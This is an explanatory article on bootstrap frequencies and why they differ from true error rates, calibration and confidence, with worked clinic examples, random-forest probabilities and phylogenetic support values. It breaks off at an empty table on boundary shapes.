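# Bootstrap frequencies as a measure of uncertainty, and why they differ from true error rates

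## What is a bootstrap frequency, and what would make it calibrated?

The bootstrap is a method for estimating how much a result would vary if someone collected the data again. Collecting new data is often expensive or impossible, so the analyst repeats the analysis on many random samples of the existing data. *Bootstrap Methods* (Efron, 1979) introduced the procedure for quantities such as a median or an error rate. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to whole predictive models by retraining a classifier on many random resamples of its training set. The bootstrap frequency of a class, for a given input, is the share of these retrained classifiers that predict that class.

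This share measures agreement among models that all learned from the same records. If 95 of 100 retrained models label a tissue sample malignant, a doctor cannot conclude from this alone that the sample has a 95 per cent chance of being malignant, because the procedure never compares a prediction with the truth. Only a separate check can show whether predictions with 95 per cent agreement are right 95 per cent of the time. Evolutionary biologists have put the same kind of percentage on the branches of evolutionary trees since 1985, and have argued over its meaning ever since.

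### From ten records to a frequency

Suppose a clinic has records of ten patients, each with one blood reading and a diagnosis. The five healthy patients had readings of 1.0, 2.0, 2.8, 3.9 and 5.6. The five ill patients had readings of 4.7, 6.4, 7.1, 8.3 and 9.5. A new patient has a reading of 5.0, and the clinic uses a simple model that predicts the diagnosis of the patient with the nearest reading. The bootstrap then works as follows.

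1. Draw one of the ten records at random, note it, and put it back. Do this ten times. The ten noted records form a bootstrap sample.
2. Train a model on the bootstrap sample. This model is a replicate.
3. Let the replicate predict a class for the new patient.
4. Repeat the first three steps with new random draws until there are B replicates.
5. Divide the number of replicates that predict "ill" by B.

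Each record must be put back after it is drawn, because ten draws without replacement would return the original ten records every time. With replacement, one round might draw the reading 5.6 three times, 2.0 twice, and 1.0, 3.9, 6.4, 8.3 and 9.5 once each. The ill patient at 4.7 is missing from this sample, so the nearest record is the healthy patient at 5.6 and the replicate predicts "healthy".

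The record at 4.7 appears in 65.1 per cent of bootstrap samples, and the prediction is "ill" whenever it does. If it is absent, the prediction is usually "healthy", because the next two nearest patients (5.6 and 3.9) were healthy. Sometimes all three are absent and the ill patient at 6.4 is nearest, so the prediction is "ill" again. This case is small enough to add up the possibilities exactly, which gives a frequency of 0.68 for "ill".

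To see how often the prediction changes, the clinic would ideally recruit ten new patients from the same population, train a model on them, and repeat this many times. It cannot do this, so Efron's method replaces the unknown population with the sample, giving each of the n records probability 1/n. Drawing n records with replacement is the same as drawing a fresh sample from this substitute population, so the spread across resamples is used to estimate the spread across fresh samples from the real population.

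The substitution would be exact if the sample had the same distribution as the population. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on the quantity being estimated, and Efron assessed it mostly through examples. In one example, a linear classifier was trained to separate two groups using ten records from each. Its error rate on the training records was lower than its error rate over the population by an average of 6.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points over 1,000 simulated data sets. Bootstrap estimates of these two numbers, each computed from a single data set, averaged 5.7 and 13.1 points. These estimates are good for such small samples, but they concern an error rate over a whole population, not the prediction for a single input.

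### Why a bootstrap sample holds 63.2 per cent of the records

Unlike fresh samples, bootstrap samples contain duplicates. A single draw misses a particular record with probability 1 − 1/n, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or 0.368, as n grows. For large n, a bootstrap sample therefore contains on average about 63.2 per cent of the original records. The remaining 36.8 per cent are called out-of-bag records and are useful for checking the frequencies. With n = 10, the expected share included is slightly higher, at 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65.1 per cent, the same figure as for the record at 4.7.

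Mendelson, Zuluaga and colleagues (2016) derived the full distribution of the number of distinct records in a replicate in *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items*. Its variance approaches n(1/e − 2/e²), or about 0.097n. With 1,000 records, a replicate contains on average about 632 distinct ones, with a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly every replicate contains about the same reduced amount of information.

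The effect of this reduction depends on the learning method. Duplicates have no effect on a nearest-neighbour model like the clinic's, so each of its replicates is in effect trained on six or seven patients. Mendelson and colleagues say more generally that the loss effectively shrinks the training set, and they expect it to matter most for unstable models with many features. The loss can be harmless, at least for accuracy. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, tried bootstrap samples twice the size of the training set, which leave out only 14 per cent of the records, and found no improvement.

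### What more replicates can and cannot remove

A computer can only train a finite number of replicates, so the frequency it reports carries some simulation error. Once the training set is fixed, the replicates are independent of one another, as Lopes (2013), in *Estimating a sharp convergence bound for randomized ensembles*, sets out formally. Counting them is then like counting heads in B tosses of a biased coin. A frequency f has a standard error of

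√(f(1 − f)/B).

For f = 0.9 and B = 100, the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. It is largest when f = 0.5. Kumar, Stecher and colleagues (2024), in *MEGA12*, a paper on software for building evolutionary trees, report that achieving a standard error of 2.5 points takes about 75 replicates when the frequency is 95 per cent, but about 390 when it is close to 50. Stricter targets take many more replicates. By a calculation that *The efficiency of different search strategies in estimating parsimony jackknife* attributes to Hedges, estimating a frequency of 95 per cent to within one point takes 1,825.

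Running more replicates reduces only this error. As B grows, the clinic's frequency settles at 0.68 for these ten patients, but a different ten would give a different limit. In Efron's classifier example, the estimate of the error-rate gap varied between data sets with a standard deviation of 0.026 at 100 replicates. Unlimited replicates would have lowered that only to about 0.023, because most of the variation came from the data.

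When the frequency is 100 per cent, the formula gives a simulation error of zero. But Kumar and colleagues cite an evolutionary tree of 86 fungal species, built from more than 1,200 genes, in which one yeast's position had 100 per cent bootstrap support although biologists dispute it.

Bootstrapping can also mean resampling the test set, the records on which a fixed model is scored. If a model gets 85 per cent of 200 test cases right, this produces an error bar of about 2.5 points on the 85 per cent. The error bar describes average performance, so it is the same for every patient. Resampling the training set instead produces a new model each time and a separate frequency for each input.

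### Bagging and random forests

Most people meet bootstrap frequencies as a by-product of bagging (short for "bootstrap aggregating"), a method Breiman proposed for improving predictions. Each replicate votes for a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. Bagging helps when small changes in the training data produce quite different models, as they do with decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each input into a final group, called a leaf, and predicts the most common class among the training records in that leaf. On simulated data with three classes, single trees had an error rate of 29.1 per cent and 50 bagged trees had 19.3 per cent. The lowest possible error rate was 14 per cent.

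Bagging did not improve nearest-neighbour models in Breiman's tests, and the clinic's example shows why. The nearest record is in about 63 per cent of the bootstrap samples, so with enough replicates its label wins the vote. The single model would have predicted the same label.

We can learn little about the frequencies themselves from bagging's accuracy, because the prediction depends only on which class wins the vote. Frequencies of 0.55 and 0.95 lead to the same prediction. Breiman's error rate was 21.8 per cent with 10 replicates, 19.4 with 25 and 19.3 with 100, and he concluded that going beyond 25 was wasted effort. That is reasonable advice for someone who wants only the winning class, but with 25 replicates a frequency of 0.9 still has a standard error of 0.06.

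A random forest adds further variety to bagged trees by restricting each split to a random subset of the features. In Breiman's original version, published in *Random Forests* (2001), "each tree casts a unit vote for the most popular class". The widely used library scikit-learn instead averages the trees' class probabilities, according to its *Ensembles* guide. A tree's probability for a class is the share of that class in the relevant leaf.

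The two rules can disagree. Suppose three trees give "ill" probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the three vote "ill", for a frequency of 0.67, but the average probability is 0.43, so averaging predicts "healthy". In Breiman's bagging experiments, the choice made almost no difference to the error rate. There is more reason to use the average as an estimate of probability, however, because a vote discards how close each tree's decision was. In his lecture slides *Bagging*, Tibshirani (2013) advises against using vote shares as class probabilities for this reason and prefers averaging. On simulated data with known true probabilities, Breiman found that averaging reduced the typical error in the estimated probabilities from 0.189 for a single tree to 0.124.

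The advantage disappears when the trees grow until every leaf contains a single class, as they commonly do in a forest. Each tree's probability is then 0 or 1, so their average is the vote share again. A number the software labels a probability may therefore be a plain bootstrap frequency.

### What calibration requires

A set of probabilities is calibrated if, among all the cases given the probability p, a proportion p turn out as predicted. The table below shows what ten patients turned out to have and the probability of illness that each of three imaginary forecasters gave them.

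| Patient | Outcome | Careful forecaster | Overconfident forecaster | Base-rate forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | ill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | ill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | ill | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | healthy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | ill | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 9 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
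| 10 | healthy | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The careful forecaster is calibrated because four of the five patients given 0.8 were ill, as was one of the five given 0.2. The overconfident forecaster sorts the patients in the same way but claims certainty, and is wrong about one patient in five. An underconfident forecaster might give these two groups 0.6 and 0.4.

A reliability diagram plots this. The analyst sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots one point per bin, with the average stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share of ill patients on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. The line through the overconfident forecaster's two points, (0, 0.2) and (1, 0.8), is flatter than the diagonal.

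The expected calibration error summarises the diagram in one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed share across the bins, weighted by the number of cases in each. The careful forecaster's error is 0 and the overconfident forecaster's is 0.2. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, point out that the measure depends heavily on the number of bins, and cite an experiment in which a perfectly calibrated model scored worse than a mediocre one because there were few data. Ten patients are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if five patients each have a 0.8 probability of being ill, exactly four of them will be ill only 41 per cent of the time.

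The base-rate forecaster in the last column gives every patient 0.5, the overall share who were ill. This makes it perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help decide whom to treat. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the similar example of a football pundit who gives the home side a 60 per cent chance in every match, whoever is playing.

This shows up in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "ill" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. Lower is better. The careful forecaster scores 0.16, the overconfident one 0.20 and the base-rate one 0.25. The overconfident forecaster beats the base-rate one, who is perfectly calibrated, because the score also rewards telling the ill from the healthy. For this reason, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* guide warns that a lower Brier score does not necessarily mean better calibration.

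Calibration also doesn't guarantee the right probability for each person. Of the five patients given 0.8, three might belong to a type that is always ill and two to a type that is ill half the time. The average is still 0.8, so the forecaster is calibrated, but the number is wrong for all five. Shaker and Hüllermeier use the term instance-wise calibration for the stricter standard of a correct probability for every input. Outside simulations, nobody can check this directly, because each patient has only one outcome and their true probability can't be observed.

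They also show how the two kinds of error trade off in a decision tree. In a small example with known probabilities, a tree with no splits is perfectly calibrated but groups unlike cases together, and its expected Brier score (summed over both classes, which doubles the usual figure) is 0.50. One split lowers the score to 0.38 and makes calibration only slightly worse. Splitting until every leaf is pure raises the score to about 0.75, because the tree then predicts only probabilities of 0 and 1, based on very few records. Replicates in a forest are often trees of this kind, so any calibration has to come from combining them.

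### Which uncertainty, and the probability of what?

Researchers divide uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty remains no matter how much data there is. For example, two patients with the same reading can have different diagnoses. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data or a better model would reduce it. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, note that the boundary between the two often depends on the model. A second blood test might explain some of the variation that appears random when a model uses only one.

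For a yes-or-no outcome such as illness, let θ be the probability of illness under one plausible model. The total variance of the outcome is the average of θ(1 − θ) over the plausible models, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of θ between them, which is the epistemic part. The uncertainty is all aleatoric if every model gives 0.5, and all epistemic if half of them give 0 and the other half give 1. The overall probability of illness is 0.5 in both cases, but more data would help only in the second. When replicates output only class labels, all the uncertainty appears epistemic, because each label corresponds to a θ of 0 or 1.

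Haußmann and colleagues further divide epistemic uncertainty into the effects of imperfect training, the particular finite data set drawn, a type of model that cannot fit the truth, and use of the model on cases unlike its training data. Resampling the training set imitates the random variation between data sets, but it cannot reveal a fault that all the replicates share, such as an unsuitable type of model or a clinic whose patients differ from those elsewhere.

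A reader could interpret the clinic's 0.68 as any of three quantities. The label probability is the chance that a patient with a reading of 5.0 is truly ill. The chance that the prediction is right is the expected share of correct diagnoses among predictions with a frequency of 0.68. The replication probability, which the resampling imitates, is the chance that a model trained on ten new patients from the same population would also predict "ill" for this patient.

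## What does the share of votes for a class estimate?

The bootstrap frequency estimates the replication probability, because each bootstrap sample stands in for a fresh sample from the population. This estimate can be poor when the training set is small. With some learning methods, the frequency is also close to the label probability, but resampling does not ensure this.

Breiman kept the two probabilities apart when he introduced bagging. For an input x, he wrote Q(j|x) for the replication probability of class j and P(j|x) for its label probability. A single model is right when it predicts j and the label turns out to be j, so its chance of being right is

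Σⱼ Q(j|x) P(j|x).

In his example, class 1 has a label probability of 0.9 and a replication probability of 0.6. A freshly trained model predicts class 1 with probability 0.6 and class 2 with probability 0.4, so it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If many such models vote, class 1 wins with 60 per cent of the votes, and that prediction is right 90 per cent of the time. Reading the vote share as the probability that the prediction is right would understate that probability by 30 percentage points.

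Voting can also reduce accuracy. If only 40 per cent of the models predicted class 1, class 2 would win the vote and be right 10 per cent of the time, while a single model would be right 42 per cent of the time. This is why Breiman warned that bagging can make a poor classifier worse.

### When every replicate agrees but the label is uncertain

The frequency can also be much higher than the label probability. Tibshirani gives a standard counterexample in his lecture slides. Suppose the label probability of class 1 is 0.75 and every replicate predicts class 1, which is the best possible prediction. The frequency is then 1, which is 25 percentage points too high as a label probability. It may still be exactly right as a replication probability, since models trained on fresh samples might also all predict class 1.

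More data can widen the gap between the vote share and the label probability. Suppose the clinic ignores blood readings and predicts whichever diagnosis is more common in its records. In both the population and the training set, 55 per cent of patients are ill, so the label probability is 0.55 however many records there are. Each replicate predicts "ill" if most patients in its bootstrap sample are ill, with a coin toss to settle ties. About 84 per cent of replicates predict "ill" with 100 records, 98 per cent with 400, and 99.9 per cent with 1,000.

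The share of ill patients in a bootstrap sample of n records varies around 55 per cent with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45/n). This falls from 5.0 percentage points at 100 records to 1.6 at 1,000, while the cut-off stays 5 points away at 50 per cent, so fewer bootstrap samples fall below it as n grows.

*Analyzing Bagging* (Bühlmann and Yu, 2002) defines a predictor as stable at an input if its prediction settles on a fixed value as the sample grows, even if that value is wrong. When a stable classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the fixed value must be 0 or 1, so the replication probability and the bootstrap frequency both approach that value.

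The exceptions lie close to the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. For a simple threshold rule, Bühlmann and Yu show that this unstable zone narrows in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 records, the clinic's bootstrap frequency would be between 5 and 95 per cent only if ill patients made up between 49.2 and 50.8 per cent of the records. The zone around a split in a small decision tree narrows more slowly, in proportion to 1/∛n.

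Averaging the models' class probabilities avoids this failure. If each of the clinic's replicates outputs the share of ill patients in its bootstrap sample, the average is 0.55 however many records there are. If the leaves in Tibshirani's example each contain about 75 per cent class 1, their average is about 0.75.

Olson and Wyner (2018) point out in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* that if every tree's leaf gave an accurate estimate of the label probability, with little variation between trees, nearly all the trees would vote the same way and the vote share would be close to 0 or 1. Vote shares are therefore least accurate as probability estimates when the individual trees estimate probabilities well.

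Averaging still depends on the quality of the probabilities being averaged. In *Improved Class Probability Estimates from Decision Tree Models*, Margineantu and Dietterich drew 1,000 training records from two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, so they knew the true probabilities. They bagged 30 trees with a Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary record of each class to every leaf. With this correction, a leaf containing only two patients, both ill, gives a probability of illness of 3/4 instead of 1. The averages put the test cases in nearly the right order, but they all lay between 0.3 and 0.7, while the true probabilities covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A doctor using such averages to treat everyone with a probability above 0.2 would have treated every patient. The correction partly caused this narrow range, but the ordering was much worse without it.

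### How votes become an average of nearby labels

Even so, vote shares from random forests often resemble label probabilities, because a fully grown tree works very differently from the clinic's majority rule. The majority rule uses every record, so its prediction hardly changes between bootstrap samples. A fully grown tree has pure leaves, often with only one record each, so its vote is the label of a record near the input.

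If patients in that region are ill with probability 0.7, a single nearby record is labelled "ill" with probability 0.7. Different trees copy the labels of different neighbours, so the share of votes is an average of nearby labels, with each record weighted by the share of trees that copy it.

The nearest-neighbour model is the simplest case. Rank the training records by their distance from the new patient. A replicate copies the i-th nearest record if that record is in its bootstrap sample and all the nearer ones are missing. The nearest i − 1 records are all missing with probability (1 − (i − 1)/n)ⁿ, and the nearest i are all missing with probability (1 − i/n)ⁿ. The weight of the i-th record is the difference:

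Vᵢ = (1 − (i − 1)/n)ⁿ − (1 − i/n)ⁿ.

*On the Rate of Convergence of the Bagged Nearest Neighbor Estimate* (Biau, Cérou and Guyader, 2010) gives a more general form of this formula that allows for bootstrap samples of other sizes. As n grows, the weight approaches e^−(i−1) − e^−i. The first four weights are then about 0.632, 0.233, 0.086 and 0.031, each about 37 per cent of the one before.

With the clinic's ten patients, the weights are slightly different: 0.651, 0.241, 0.079, 0.022 and 0.005 for the five nearest. For the new patient with a reading of 5.0, the nearest, fourth-nearest and fifth-nearest patients were ill, and their weights add up to the 0.68 found earlier. Nearly all of that comes from the nearest patient, at 4.7, and if that patient had been healthy, the frequency would have been 0.03.

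Now suppose the clinic has so many records that the closest neighbours all have the same label probability as the new patient, 0.7. The weights add up to 1, so the frequency averages 0.7 over possible training sets. Its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × ΣVᵢ². For large n, ΣVᵢ² is 0.462, so the standard deviation is √(0.21 × 0.462) = 0.31. The clinic would get about as much variation if it estimated the probability by averaging two patients' labels equally (1/0.462 ≈ 2.2).

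The labels of the two nearest records largely determine the result:

| Nearest record | Second nearest | Chance of this pair | Frequency of "ill" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ill | ill | 0.49 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| ill | healthy | 0.21 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| healthy | ill | 0.21 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| healthy | healthy | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.14 |

Only the second row contains the true value of 0.7. No frequency can fall between 0.37 and 0.63, so if a patient's label probability is 0.5, the frequency is off by at least 13 percentage points.

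The average is right because a nearest-neighbour model copies a label instead of choosing the more likely class. If the clinic collected a new sample, the nearest neighbour would be ill with probability 0.7, so the replication probability equals the label probability. By Bühlmann and Yu's definition, the model is unstable here because its prediction depends on one random label, however large the sample is.

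The frequency also differs from the chance that the prediction is right. The nearest record has more than half the weight, so the bagged prediction always matches that record's label. When that label is "ill", the frequency of "ill" averages 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.7 = 0.89, and the prediction is right 70 per cent of the time. When the label is "healthy", the frequency of "healthy" averages 0.74, and the prediction is right only 30 per cent of the time. Over both cases, the winning class has an average frequency of 0.85 and is right 58 per cent of the time. As an estimate of a class's probability, the frequency is unbiased for a class named in advance, such as "ill", but much too high for whichever class wins.

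More records would not reduce the standard deviation of 0.31, because they bring the neighbours closer without changing the weights. *Infinite random forests for imbalanced classification tasks* (2024) separates bias from variance for a single nearest neighbour. With n records and d features, the bias from the neighbour being unlike the input shrinks at a rate of n^(−1/d), while the variance from the neighbour's random label remains. At that rate, ten times as many records cut the bias by 90% with one feature, but by only about 20% with ten.

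The weights do change if the bootstrap samples are smaller than the training set. Hall and Samworth (2005) prove in *Properties of bagged nearest neighbour classifiers* that, for large n, bagging improves the accuracy of nearest-neighbour classifiers when the samples are less than 69 per cent of the size of the training set. At 69 per cent, the weight of the nearest record drops to one half, and below that the other records together can outvote it.

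### Random forests as weighted averages

Biau and colleagues studied the bagged nearest neighbour partly because it resembles a random forest. They cite work by Lin and Jeon (2006) that connects the two through layered nearest neighbours. A record is a layered nearest neighbour of an input if the box with the record and the input at opposite corners contains no other record. A leaf is also a box, so if it contains the input and only one record, that record must be a layered nearest neighbour among the records the tree learned from. An input can have many layered nearest neighbours, some of them far away along some features, and the forest's settings affect which ones the trees use.

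Olson and Wyner describe this choice in terms of kernel regression, a method that estimates a probability by averaging the labels of known cases, with more weight on cases similar to the input. The kernel is the function that measures similarity. For a random forest, they use the proximity K(x, z), which is the share of trees in which x and z land in the same leaf. The estimate for an input x₀ is then

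Σᵢ K(x₀, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σᵢ K(x₀, xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if record i belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. If every leaf contains exactly one record, this is the same as the share of votes. With larger leaves the two can differ, because the formula gives more weight to trees that put more records in the leaf with x₀.

A kernel that is too wide includes records with different label probabilities, and one that is too narrow relies on too few labels. A forest's kernel can have different widths along different features, and ideally it is narrow along features that affect the label and wide along those that don't. Olson and Wyner argue that this shape depends largely on the number of features the algorithm may consider at each split.

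They demonstrate this with a simulation of 1,000 records with 50 features, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Only the first feature affects the label. The probability of class 1 is 0.3 if that feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise, so the lowest possible error rate is 30 per cent. They trained one forest with a single random candidate feature per split and another with 30. Both reached that error rate, but the vote shares clustered around the true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 only in the forest with 30 candidates. With one candidate, they were pushed towards 0.5.

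To find the reason, Olson and Wyner took one input with a positive first feature and plotted the training records that shared a leaf with it. These records were concentrated on the positive side in the forest with 30 candidates, where the label probability is also 0.7, but came from both sides in the forest with one candidate.

This barely affects the error rate. If a share w of the weight goes to records on the correct side, the expected vote share for class 1 is 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w), or 0.3 + 0.4w. This is 0.54 for w = 0.6 and 0.7 for w = 1, so class 1 wins in both cases. Olson and Wyner point out that a forest of 500 trees needs only 251 correct votes to classify a record correctly.

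Their simplified mathematical model of a forest explains how the candidates change the kernel. In this model, a split uses an informative feature whenever one is among the candidates. With one informative feature out of 50, that happens in 2 per cent of splits with one candidate and 60 per cent with 30. If pⱼ is the chance that a split uses feature j and M is the number of leaves, the proximity of two points at distances xⱼ along each feature is roughly

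exp(−log M × Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ).

With one candidate, all the pⱼ are 0.02, so proximity falls equally fast in every direction. With 30 candidates, it falls about 70 times as fast along the informative feature as along any other.

This simulation also shows that the results depend heavily on whether trees vote or report probabilities. Olson and Wyner note that a tree with a single split would do very well here. It would split the first feature near zero, and its two leaves would contain about 30 and 70 per cent class 1. But if many such trees voted, nearly all of them would choose the same class, and the frequencies would go to 0 or 1.

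### The argument from consistency

Malley and colleagues (2012) and Kruppa and colleagues (2014) recommend estimating probabilities with regression forests. A regression forest predicts a number by averaging the values in each leaf and then averaging over the trees. Under certain conditions, regression forests are provably consistent, meaning that their predictions converge to the true average outcome as the data grow. When labels are coded 0 and 1, that average is the probability of label 1, so a consistent forest's predictions converge to the correct probability.

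Olson and Wyner object that this has too little bearing on the forests people actually train. They report that regression forests behave the same way in their 50-feature simulation, even with a very large training set, but they give no figures for this.

They also show that regression and classification forests are almost the same algorithm when there are two classes. A regression tree chooses the split that leaves the smallest squared error within the two resulting groups. In a group of N records with a share p of ones, this error is

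Np(1 − p)² + N(1 − p)p² = Np(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the Gini criterion, which classification trees commonly use to choose their splits. The two kinds of forest therefore grow the same trees if their settings match. They differ in whether they average or vote, and in the default number of candidate features in common software. Regression forests default to a third of the features, and classification forests to the square root of their number. With 50 features, that is about 17 and 7. Olson and Wyner suspect that this difference in defaults explains much of the apparent advantage of regression forests.

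To test this, they compared both kinds at equal numbers of candidates on six real data sets with 50 added features of pure noise. In five of the six, averages and votes had no detectable difference in the error of their estimated probabilities, measured against the actual labels. In the sixth, a set of tic-tac-toe positions, votes did better. However, averages were clearly better on four of six simulated data sets with known probabilities, with a typical error of 0.149 against 0.161 in one of them. These results fit the earlier argument, because deep trees have nearly pure leaves, so there is little extra information for averaging to preserve.

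Considering more features at each split does not always reduce the error. On a simulated data set with only three features, bagged trees that considered every feature at each split had a typical error of 0.184, while trees that split completely at random had a typical error of 0.136. This is probably because trees with random splits differ more from one another and so spread the weight over more records.

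The right number of candidates therefore depends on the data, and the error rate is a poor guide for choosing it. On one of the real data sets, which consists of DNA sequences, the error rate was about the same for any number of candidates above four. But the error in the probabilities was about 0.22 with four candidates and kept falling until there were about 30, when it was close to 0.1.

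## Does a frequency of 95 per cent mean 95 per cent confidence in the prediction?

In statistics, a conclusion with 95 per cent confidence comes from a procedure that reaches a false conclusion in at most 5 per cent of samples. A bootstrap frequency of 95 per cent can meet this standard in simple cases, but only for a conclusion about the population, such as "most of this clinic's patients are ill". It doesn't mean that the next patient has a 95 per cent chance of being ill, or that 95 per cent of fresh training sets would lead to the same prediction.

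Confidence is harder to measure for a predicted class than for an average, because the class is a yes-or-no function of the training set. Small changes to the records usually have no effect on the prediction until one more change flips it. The bootstrap frequency depends on how close the training set is to the point where the prediction flips.

### A sample mean and a threshold

The clinic's majority rule is the simplest example. It predicts "ill" if more than 50 per cent of the recorded patients are ill, so it compares a sample mean with a threshold. The earlier calculation assumed that the share of ill patients in the training set was exactly the population's share, 55 per cent. In practice, that share varies from one training set to another, so the bootstrap frequency varies too.

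Let d be the distance from the population's share to the threshold, measured in standard errors. With 100 records the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so d is about 1. The share in the clinic's own records is then d + Z standard errors above the threshold, where Z is random noise with a standard normal distribution. Bootstrap samples scatter around the clinic's own share with roughly the same standard error, so the frequency of "ill" is about

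Φ(d + Z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. The replication probability is Φ(d). The bootstrap therefore uses the right formula with a noisy distance. Bühlmann and Yu prove that this holds in large samples for any threshold rule that uses an approximately normal estimate, as long as the bootstrap reproduces the estimate's variation correctly.

More data do not make the frequency less noisy for a population at the threshold. There, d is 0 and the replication probability is 0.5, but the frequency is Φ(Z), which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Whether the clinic has 100 records or a million, one training set in ten gives a frequency above 0.95 to either "ill" or "healthy" (5 per cent for each).

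The table shows how the frequency behaves further from the threshold.

| Replication probability | Average frequency | Middle 80 per cent of frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.64 to 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

The averages are too low because two errors add up. The clinic's sample differs from the population, and each bootstrap sample differs from the clinic's sample. The combined variance is twice that of one error, so the average frequency is Φ(d/√2). A replication probability of 0.95 corresponds to d = 1.645, which gives an average frequency of 0.88. The median frequency is still correct. Half of all training sets give a value above 0.95 and half give one below, but values can fall much further below 0.95 than they can rise above it.

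Bühlmann and Yu use the same calculation to explain why bagging helps. At the threshold, a single model's prediction is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4. The bagged value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Bagging cuts the variance to a third at the threshold, and it lowers the mean squared error within about 2.3 standard errors of the threshold. But a variance of 1/12 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29, which is large for an estimate of a probability.

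The frequency works better as a confidence level. If ill patients are not a majority in the population, the frequency of "ill" exceeds 0.95 in at most 5 per cent of training sets. One minus the frequency therefore works as a P value, the probability of getting data at least this favourable to "ill" if the population were exactly at the threshold. This holds only if the clinic chooses the class before looking at the data. If it tests whichever class the data favour, the error rate at the threshold is 10 per cent.

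A P value also does not measure how often such conclusions are wrong in practice, because that depends on how far real populations are from the threshold. Suppose many clinics use the majority rule, half of them with populations 3 standard errors above the threshold and half 3 standard errors below it. Among clinics where "ill" has a frequency of 0.70, ill patients are the majority 96 per cent of the time, so the frequency greatly understates how reliable the conclusion is. If the populations are instead half a standard error above or below, a frequency of 0.95 overstates the reliability, because the conclusion is right only 84 per cent of the time.

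### Percentages on evolutionary trees

Biologists have argued over a similar problem with evolutionary trees, which show how species descend from common ancestors. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. To infer a tree, biologists often use a table with one row per species and one column per position in their DNA. Felsenstein (1985), in *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies*, proposed using the bootstrap to put confidence limits on such trees. The analyst keeps all the species, resamples the columns with replacement, and builds a new tree from each bootstrap sample. The frequency of a clade is the share of these trees that contain it. The columns correspond to patient records, and the presence or absence of a clade to a predicted class.

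Hillis and Bull (1993), in *An Empirical-Test of Bootstrapping as a Method for Assessing Confidence*, tested two interpretations of this percentage, as repeatability (the chance that a new sample of characters would give the same clade) and as accuracy (the chance that the clade is real). They used computer simulations and a laboratory-evolved lineage with a known history, and built trees by parsimony, which looks for the tree with the fewest evolutionary changes.

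They found the frequencies so imprecise as estimates of repeatability that they were "virtually useless", except when the true probability was close to 1. The wide ranges in the table above suggest why. As estimates of accuracy, the frequencies were usually too low. A frequency of at least 70 per cent usually meant at least a 95 per cent probability that the clade was real, provided that all lineages evolved at equal rates, the tree was symmetric, and no more than 20 per cent of the characters changed between branching points. When rates of change were very high or very unequal, frequencies above 50 per cent overestimated accuracy.

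The example with many clinics reproduces both patterns. If most clades are far from the point at which the tree would change, a modest frequency can accompany high accuracy. Very rapid change makes the characters nearly random, which leaves little evidence and brings the clades closer to that point. Unequal rates of change can also cause a tree-building method to repeat the same mistake in nearly every replicate.

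Many biologists adopted the 70 per cent figure without its conditions. Simmons and Norton (2014) counted 2,123 citations of Hillis and Bull's paper by September 2014, the large majority of which used it to justify treating frequencies of at least 70 per cent as strong support. *An Evolving View of Phylogenetic Support* (Simon 2020) describes the figure as specific to the examples that Hillis and Bull examined. It also recounts Felsenstein and Kishino's 1993 reply that nobody had intended the percentage to measure accuracy. They interpreted one minus the frequency as a P value for the hypothesis that the clade does not exist.

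### Straight and curved boundaries

In *Bootstrap confidence levels for phylogenetic trees*, Efron, Halloran and Holmes (1996) set out to show that bootstrap frequencies are not systematically too low. They picture every possible data set as a point on a map with one region for each tree the method could produce, so the estimated tree changes only at the boundaries between regions.

They attribute the supposed bias to comparing the bootstrap trees with the true tree, which adds two errors together, as in the threshold example. The bootstrap instead uses the differences between the bootstrap trees and the estimated tree to infer how far the estimated tree might be from the truth.

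They found a different fault, which depends on the shape of the boundary. Suppose a map has two coordinates, each measured with a standard error of 1, and the estimate is at (4.5, 0). In one case, the boundary is a straight line, and the rival region contains every point with a first coordinate of 3 or less. In the other, the rival region is a disk of radius 3 around the origin. In both cases, the nearest boundary point is (3, 0), which is 1.5 standard errors from the estimate.

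Efron and colleagues find the bootstrap frequency by scattering points around the estimate and calculating the share that stay in its region. They find the confidence level by scattering points around (3, 0) instead and calculating the share that fall less far into the estimate's region than the estimate did. Like a hypothesis test, this second calculation measures how surprising the data would be if the truth lay on the boundary.

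| Boundary of the rival region | Bootstrap frequency | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
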